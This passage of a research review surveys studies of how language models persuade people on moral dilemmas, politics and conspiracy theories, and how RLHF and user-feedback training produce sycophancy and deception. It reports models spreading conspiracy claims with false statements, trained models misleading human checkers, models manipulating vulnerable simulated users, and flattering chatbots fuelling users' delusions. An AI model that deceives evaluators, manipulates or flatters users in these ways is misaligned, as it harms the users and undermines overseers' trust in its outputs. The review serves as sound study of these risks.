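The scores cannot show whether people adopted a principle or just accepted verdicts. Suppose the woman in the example ignored the chatbot's reasoning, but took its verdict on half the dilemmas and kept her own answers on the rest. A chatbot that argues from consequences should tell her to refuse every congruent harm and accept every incongruent one. She would then refuse 5 + 4 = 9 congruent harms and 0 + 3 = 3 incongruent ones, which matches the second row of the table. A rule-based chatbot should tell her to refuse every harm, so she would refuse 5 + 4 = 9 congruent harms and 5 + 3 = 8 incongruent ones, which matches the third row.

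If a participant follows the consequence-based chatbot's verdicts, her deontological score (*D*) stays the same however often she does so, because her refusals in incongruent dilemmas shrink in the same proportion as 1 − *U*, where *U* is her utilitarian score. Following the rule-based chatbot's verdicts raises *D* but also lowers *U*. Lyu and colleagues found this pattern clearly in their second study, where the rule-based chatbot lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75 standard deviations relative to people who had no chatbot, and the consequence-based one hardly affected deontological scores. In the first study, the rule-based chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores, but the difference could have been due to chance. A real change of principle could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that people were only following verdicts.

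The first study also had no group without a chatbot. Comparing its two groups still gives good evidence that the chatbots caused the difference, because anything that affected both groups equally, such as becoming used to the dilemmas, would cancel out. To find out whether people had internalised a principle, the researchers could have added new dilemmas that participants could not answer from memory to the final test.

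### From dilemmas to policies

The second study did include questions that the chatbots had not discussed. It randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to the rule-based chatbot, the consequence-based chatbot or no chatbot. After judging the dilemmas, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 11 proposed policies, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. The main results concern *indirect effects*, the part of a chatbot's influence that appears to pass through people's scores on the dilemmas.

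The rule-based chatbot raised the average deontological score by 0.63 points. Among otherwise similar people, each additional point was associated with about 0.8 points less support for the abortion policy. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.52. For the other policies, the indirect effects on agreement ranged from −0.20 for the death penalty to −0.44 for compulsory vaccination. The death penalty effect could be due to chance. The indirect effects on willingness to vote for a policy were also negative for all 11. The consequence-based chatbot had no reliable indirect effect on any policy.

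The chatbot caused the rise in deontological scores, since the researchers assigned participants to it at random, but the link between those scores and policy views is only correlational. Religious people, for instance, may refuse to smother the baby and also oppose abortion, without one view causing the other. An indirect effect of −0.52 therefore doesn't mean that talking to the chatbot lowered support for abortion rights by half a point. Comparing the average ratings of the chatbot and control groups would test this more directly.

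It is also odd that one principle should count against both abortion rights and the death penalty, and against both gun restrictions and torture. Lyu and colleagues had predicted a general drop in support, because people who worry about doing wrong may prefer to leave existing policy alone. Participants may also have got into the habit of saying no after repeatedly refusing to cause harm in the dilemmas. Since the study described every policy as new, saying no always meant no change. Including some proposals to repeal existing laws would have shown whether people were applying a moral rule to the policies or just avoiding change.

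### Following the argument or the verdict

Only two of these experiments compared recommendations with and without reasons, and in both the two kinds were about equally persuasive. This fits psychologists' finding that people with nothing at stake tend to rely on cues other than the quality of the arguments. Participants would not actually push anyone off a bridge or lose $100 on a laptop. They only had to pick a position on a scale, and taking the advice was an easy way to do it. People seem most likely to take the advice when they find the decision difficult, and they seem to stop when the advice is obviously absurd.

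Reasons may still matter in other cases. The reasons in both experiments repeated what readers could already see in the dilemma, whereas many philosophical arguments contain a premise or comparison that the reader has never considered. The students who bought less meat after studying its ethics had much more material to consider than four sentences from a chatbot. No chatbot experiment has compared an equally substantial argument with a verdict alone.

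A better experiment would give every reader the same recommendation with either no reasons, a sound argument or an argument containing a subtle mistake. Readers would then judge a new case that the argument covers but the chatbot has not discussed, which would show whether they had followed the argument or only accepted the verdict. Comparing responses to the sound and flawed arguments would show whether readers can tell them apart. Landes and colleagues' third experiment could not test this because its absurd reasons were too easy to spot.

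If people mostly follow verdicts, it matters which verdicts a popular chatbot gives. Krügel and colleagues found that by their second experiment, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. Yet *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, a 2025 paper, reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A company could use such an update to shift many users' answers in the same direction without giving any of them a better argument.

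All these experiments tested sacrificial dilemmas or everyday choices, except for some of Ikeda's, which concerned decisions that were not moral. None had a language model argue about free will, personal identity, consciousness, the moral status of animals, obligations to future people or whether there are moral truths. None used a long argument with a surprising conclusion, such as Pascal's mugging. Readers might be easier to influence on these subjects, because few people have a confident opinion about whether a copy of a person is the same person. But they could also decline to take a view, whereas the participants given trolley problems had to make a judgment.

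## Language models arguing about politics and conspiracy theories

Researchers have run much larger experiments on politics and conspiracy theories than on moral dilemmas. Arguments on these subjects contain many factual claims, so researchers can check whether a model's claims are accurate and whether accuracy affects how persuasive it is. The largest set of experiments, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Over 76,000 participants each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

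### What makes a model persuasive

*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a study it took part in, reports that larger models were somewhat more persuasive than smaller ones, but that the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text mattered more. Two versions of the same commercial model, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would have predicted from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. A small, freely available model was at least as persuasive as much larger commercial ones when a second model picked the best of its draft replies.

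Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. If the basic instruction moved people 8 points, the factual one would have moved them about 10. None of the other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, helped as much. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point.

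The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI suggests that a model supplying more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones and starts using weaker material. This explanation doesn't require false claims to be more persuasive than true ones.

Other experiments suggest that information matters too. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes this study and a related one on elections. In the election study, chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. Chatbots that had to argue without facts were far less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which is about conspiracy theories, a model that supplied relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone worked as well as one that was trying to persuade.

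Presentation seems to matter less. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) gave people the same arguments in different styles. One version of their chatbot asked reflective questions intended to help people persuade themselves, instead of debating them. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), a check of the messages confirmed that every version used the same facts and claims. People moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view, with little difference between styles.

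### Machines against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, a listener rated one of ten UK policy proposals, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

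The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. There were also 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models moved listeners about 13 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, and beat every group:

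| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

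Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it exactly tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

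The AI's advantage therefore depends partly on the medium. The experiment stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A debater took 95 seconds to type 54 words. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute could say nearly 240 in that time, so the gap might be much smaller in speech. But people now do much of their arguing in writing, and no human can write as fast as an AI.

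Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims also accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 per cent. Both figures would be lower for individual conversations. The researchers did not set the number of claims directly, and limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies changed other things, such as how much time listeners had to think of objections. In *Just the Facts*, shorter replies did not detectably weaken the effect, so a few facts that answer someone's particular reasons may sometimes be enough.

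Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular listener. Or listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, like the students with nothing at stake who found nine weak arguments more convincing than three. Under the second explanation, presenting many claims amounts to a small search for an argument that works on that listener. If each claim independently has a 2 per cent chance of convincing the listener, 12 claims have a 22 per cent chance of including one that does, and 37 claims have a 53 per cent chance.

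The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. Methods that change opinions do not necessarily change conduct. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. The AI that raised money for Save the Children concentrated on what an individual donation would achieve.

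### Whether truth has an advantage

If people are good at judging arguments, a model should be better at persuading them of true claims than of false ones. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they accepted by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This early evidence was encouraging, but the model argued only against the theories, so the study couldn't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for them.

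Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested both directions. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each to a model that argued for it or against it. A separate check classified 91 per cent of the theories in the first three studies as false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. In most of the studies, the models had permission to lie. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation:

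| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

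When the models could lie, neither direction had a consistent advantage. The models that lied most were not the most persuasive. Lies made up about half as large a share of Claude's claims as of Gemini's, but Claude raised belief more.

In the first study, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and said they had learned more from the supporting arguments. Their trust in AI also rose more after a model had misled them. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, listeners' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was false.

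Very large changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first study, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it, a ratio of about 2.3. If a listener knew only that a model had been assigned a side at random and had moved her that far, this would be modest evidence that it was arguing for the truth. Some of the difference may be because people started at about 55 on average, so they had more room to move down than up.

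Quiz questions have known answers, so they make it easier to test whether persuasion helps or misleads people. In Schoenegger and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz for money talked to a persuader who argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than paid human persuaders in both cases, raising people's scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones. Its influence declined over repeated conversations, but the human persuaders' influence did not. People may have learned to discount its arguments, which is easier in a quiz than in a dispute where they never find out who was right.

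Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that their models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for such language did not reduce the AI's lead.

#### Telling a model to be accurate

The third row of the table shows what happened when Costello and colleagues added a simple safeguard, telling the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two thirds and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, which lowered belief by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it was about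 64 per cent as persuasive as without the instruction.

GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without the instruction. When it was supposed to promote the theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations and lowered belief by 14 points. The other three recent models in the study mostly did what they were told.

A rule requiring accuracy cannot prevent all deception, because people can mislead with true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, models arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by about 11 points in each of the first two studies and by 5 in the third. A model can truthfully mention that a government once ran secret medical experiments and let the listener infer that it is running one now. Yudkowsky's coin-flipper misled in a similar way by truthfully reporting three heads and omitting the tails, which checking each sentence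 would not reveal.

Corrections worked well. After the first study, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, came from the same source that had misled them, and addressed the exact claims they had just read. Few people who come across a false argument online get such a thorough correction.

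People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said whether they would share it. The share willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a model argued against the theory. It rose by at most 9 points after a model argued in favour, and that rise could be due to chance. This fits Hugo Mercier's view that people take more care when being wrong would harm them, for example by damaging their reputation.

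### Knowing that a machine is arguing

In many of these studies people knew they were talking to an AI, which can make them easier to persuade. In experiments described in Geoff Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some people thought their partner was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They may have seen no point in trying to change an AI's mind, since many people in earlier pilot studies had said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion or has a fixed one.

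Telling people what the AI is trying to do may help more than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK, in which disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect on their political views. In *Just the Facts*, however, a similar warning did not detectably reduce the effect of arguments against conspiracy theories. The results may differ because a warning makes people less willing to take a speaker's word for something, which matters less if the facts are specific enough to judge on their own.

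### Why the effects are hard to find outside experiments

Karthik Tadepalli argues in a LessWrong post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), that language models' success at persuasion in experiments has not carried over to the real world. If models persuade better than champion debaters, and any campaign can use one, their influence should be visible somewhere, and he asks why it isn't. Simon also thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

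The strongest evidence for this comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

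Kalla concludes that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users listen to an argument. The result is weaker evidence about how an argument affects people who do hear it. The average effect may have been small because the covert arguments were weak, or because most people didn't talk to their chatbot about economic policy. If one person in ten had a conversation that moved her 0.34 standard deviations, and nobody else moved, the average would also be 0.034.

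Political campaigns face the same problem of reaching people. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations between voters and AI agents, or roughly one for every 86 messages. If each conversation moved a voter by 13 points, and every message went to a different person, the average shift among everyone the firm contacted would be about 0.15 points, too small for any opinion poll to detect. If the other party's texts are equally effective, the effects may also cancel out.

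Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a study of 160 Americans who asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election in the last days before the midterms. ChatGPT made an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When it could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly further towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Such a slant would tend to strengthen people's existing opinions, so an experiment that measured only whether people switched sides would miss this effect.

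The effects also fade. Vanguard quotes Rand, an author of both the election and the political experiments, as saying that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of their listeners after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations had disappeared. Any effect lasting that long after one conversation is unusual, but a campaign could not rely on a conversation held many months before an election to change a vote.

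Covert influence can be strong when it concerns something the person is already working on. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to argue honestly and give up its preference if the evidence supported the other option.

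The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those who initially disagreed with the agent changed their minds 60 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who initially agreed. Afterwards, 52 per cent regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The sample was small, and the researchers had made the agents' preferences stronger than they would normally be. Still, the analysts were experts at the task. They had also asked for help with the question on which the agent was biased, whereas the chatbot in Kalla's experiment had to wait for its subject to come up.

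### How much carries over to philosophy

Much of the measured persuasive effect comes from supplying facts, but many philosophical disputes do not depend on facts that either side is missing. Two people can know exactly how a machine would scan, destroy and rebuild a traveller and still disagree about whether she survives. A model that persuaded people about politics because it could make 37 factual claims in a conversation would have fewer to make in such a dispute, as in the experiments on moral dilemmas.

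Other philosophical arguments depend on facts. Whether it is wrong to eat fish depends partly on whether fish feel pain, and a model can supply a lot of neuroscience on that question. The 50-minute talk that reduced students' meat purchases for three years also relied mostly on factual claims. For such arguments, the political results are a reasonable guide to how much a model could change people's minds, though moral views may be easier or harder to change than views on a tax.

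Whether models keep their persuasive advantage on purely conceptual questions depends on why long lists of claims persuade people. If each fact adds a little evidence, models should lose much of their advantage when they have no more facts to cite. If a long list works because it is more likely to include the point that matters to the listener, a model can list thought experiments, analogies and objections instead. If people take a long list as a sign of a strong case, the items hardly need to be facts, or even good points. Hackenburg and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

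The safeguards depend on facts more clearly than the persuasion does. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate worked because GPT-4o could identify many of the claims it would otherwise have made as false. But a model arguing that the traveller survives could accurately report that many philosophers think psychological continuity is what matters, describe three thought experiments that support them, and omit the one that most strongly challenges that view. A fact-checker would find no false statements. The corrections worked because a second model could show that particular claims were untrue. In philosophy, the nearest equivalent to such a correction is the best argument for the other side, which may itself be wrong.

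Listeners may also be easier to persuade about personal identity. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and most people are unsure about personal identity. In the political experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly larger among listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more), and few people know much about the literature on personal identity.

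Kalla's result is somewhat reassuring, but mainly about people who never raise the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she would survive the machine has chosen the conversation, so she is more like the people who had one open discussion and whose views moved ten times as far. Most of the effect will probably fade within a year if she never returns to the question, but none of these experiments shows what would happen if she came back every evening.

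## Models trained on approval and conversations that reinforce beliefs

In most of those experiments, researchers told the models which side to argue. A chatbot can also change people's beliefs without being told to, because developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. If someone brings the same idea to a chatbot every evening, the chatbot may agree and elaborate each time, and the person may become far more confident in the idea without hearing a good argument for it.

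### How training on human feedback works

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further on human feedback, in four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. People say which answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

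Developers usually train the reward model on the assumption that raters' preference between two answers depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. If one answer scores *d* more than another, the probability that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This is 50 per cent when *d* is zero and 60 per cent when *d* is 0.41.

Raters may want correct answers, but they can only reward answers that seem correct to them. If they also like hearing that the user is right, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the ideal case, the last step of training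 multiplies the original probability of each answer by e raised to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors higher scores. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time before this training. Raters prefer agreement to correction 60 per cent of the time, so answers that agree score 0.41 higher than corrections. After training, the model agrees 27 per cent of the time if β is 1, 65 per cent if β is 5 and 94 per cent if β is 10. Agreement increases even though nobody wanted the model to mislead anyone and raters preferred the correction 40 per cent of the time.

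The effect is small if the model would almost never have agreed before training, because this kind of training only changes how often the model gives answers it might already have given. The effect is therefore smaller for questions about the boiling point of water than for questions about personal identity, where a model could easily argue for several views. Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory on real models, and report that score differences favouring agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

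Some direct evidence indicates that raters have this bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites a finding that models endorse either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose version they hear. If a chatbot tells a woman she was right to break a promise to her sister, but would have sided with the sister if the sister had asked, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change either sister's mind.

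Challenging the chatbot may not help much. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models learn to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their answer was wrong. The paper's results are consistent with human feedback causing this tendency, but it did not examine the models' internal workings. When a model gives way to an objection, the user cannot tell whether it has recognised a mistake or is deferring to them.

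Developers can avoid relying on raters where software can check the answer, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. Software can't check the answers to most philosophical questions. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and people disagree about which ethical beliefs are false.

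### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Readers with access to the story then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and experienced programmers had ten minutes to check them.

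Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their wrong answers:

| Percentage of wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for this task | 41 | 65 |
| Story questions, general reward model | 47 | 70 |
| Programs | 30 | 48 |

If readers accepted 75 per cent of right answers both before and after training, those in the first row would have been about 1.8 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one before training, and about 1.2 times as likely after it. Their approval would then be almost no evidence that an answer was right. The trained model invented more believable statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote faulty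 programs that were harder to read but passed the checkers' own tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they later found in the code behind the story experiments. During training, the software cut each story off so early that roughly 87 per cent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When they reran the training, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

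Chandna and his co-authors then corrected the experiment that used the general reward model. They used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, which seems to have also depended on the older model or other details. They did not correct the other two experiments or repeat the tests with human readers. They report that Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

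The original result is now weak evidence about ordinary training, in which a model can usually raise its score by being right. It may be better evidence about philosophy. Most of the story was missing, which the experimenters did not intend, so the model could not work out the answer and the reward model could not check it. The model could score well only by sounding convincing. A model arguing about whether a copied person survives is in much the same position, because its raters have no text to check its answer against.

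### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. This feedback costs them almost nothing, but it creates a new way for training to go wrong, because the model often has a good deal of information about its user and can learn what works on people like her. A model trained on paid raters' judgments can learn only what works on raters in general, because it has no information about the rater who will judge its answer.

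*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. In imitation therapy sessions, the users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. In another test, the users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view a question implied, however extreme.

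Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy sessions, even when it supplied three quarters of the training examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but not in others. In a test where the chatbot had to book tickets with faulty software, this filter stopped it from falsely claiming that it had made the booking, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change, because a model that behaves badly with one user in fifty looks normal on average.

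Language models played all the users in these experiments, and simulated listeners can respond very differently from people. A similar failure has since occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it the same month because it flattered users so much that it became unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a user who told the model that they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", to which it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed such failures to training that gave too much weight to short-term signs of approval. Chandna and colleagues, who are sceptical of Wen's experiment, accept that training on users' feedback has caused this problem in practice.

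Real users also seem to approve of some conversations that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's chatbot Claude had rated. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance because Claude had endorsed a doubtful belief or made an important decision for the user. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, and these users often said they regretted it. We would expect this pattern if people mark down only the mistakes they notice.

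Developers don't have to train on such ratings directly, and they now combine human feedback with other methods, including examples written to follow a set of principles. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models by having it pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement. Picking the highest-scoring answer did not change the rate of bad answers much. Although users seemed to prefer such answers, the reward model neither favoured them nor reliably steered Claude away from them.

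### How agreement can mislead a careful user

Small agreements can add up over a long conversation. For example, a user suggests that consciousness might be a field that fills space, and the chatbot calls this a deep insight and connects it to quantum physics. The next evening, she starts from that connection rather than her original guess, and the chatbot elaborates on it. In effect, she has searched for a persuasive case for her own idea, keeping the parts the chatbot praised. Unlike the models in the political experiments, the chatbot was not promoting a predetermined conclusion.

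Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that this can happen even to someone who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' theorem. In their model, a user starts out 50 per cent confident that a vaccine is dangerous, when it is in fact safe. In each round, she says that it is either safe or dangerous, with a probability equal to her current confidence in that opinion. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it. It tells her one of them, and she updates her belief.

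An impartial chatbot picks one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one says whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes up a fact if neither real one supports it. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply suggesting that the vaccine is dangerous multiplies her odds that it is dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she gets twelve more replies suggesting danger than safety, her belief that the vaccine is dangerous rises from 50 per cent to 99.2 per cent. If the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, half of all users become at least 99 per cent sure of the false belief. Each user's final belief depends on the opinions she happened to voice early on.

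Forbidding the chatbot to make things up helps, but it can still choose which true fact to report. If she says the vaccine is dangerous, it can find a real fact on her side unless both facts point to safety, so it succeeds 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she says the vaccine is safe, it mentions a fact against the vaccine only when both facts are of that kind, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that she hears a misleading fact therefore depends on what she already believes:

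| Misleading facts so far, minus facts pointing to the truth | Her confidence that the vaccine is dangerous | Chance the next fact is misleading, impartial chatbot | Chance the next fact is misleading, truthful but sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 64% |

At first the sycophantic chatbot is no worse than the impartial one. But once her confidence in the false belief passes about 71 per cent, most of the facts she hears support it, and she tends to move further from the truth. With these numbers, about 15 per cent of the sycophantic chatbot's users would eventually become 99 per cent sure that the vaccine is dangerous, even though every statement they heard was true. The figure for an impartial chatbot is below 1 per cent.

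Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how sycophantic it is from its replies. Far fewer of these users reached near-certainty in the false belief, but some still did. The risk was greatest when the chatbot was sycophantic about half the time or less, because users soon noticed one that nearly always agreed with them. Users also found it harder to detect a chatbot that selected true facts than one that made up false ones, and the former misled them more often.

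The users who don't suspect sycophancy are "ideal", as the paper's title has it, in that they calculate correctly, but they start from a false assumption about where their evidence comes from. Those who do suspect it are more like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, who knows what the prosecutor is doing and still convicts some innocent people. The model shows that a person can go badly wrong in this way without being careless, but its numbers are illustrative and don't measure how many people do.

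It may also be too optimistic about philosophy. A user who asks about vaccines receives facts she knows how to weigh, and an honest selection of them would bring her back to the truth. A user who asks whether consciousness pervades space has no comparable supply of facts. If she counts each agreeable reply as evidence, she is closer to the user whose chatbot makes everything up, and her conclusion will depend largely on the idea she started with.

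### Reported cases

Chandra and colleagues summarise several cases from news reports. The *New York Times* reported that Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by "unplugging his mind". On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

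Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. Experiments and interviews have found that some users become sceptical when they notice the flattery, while others accept it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

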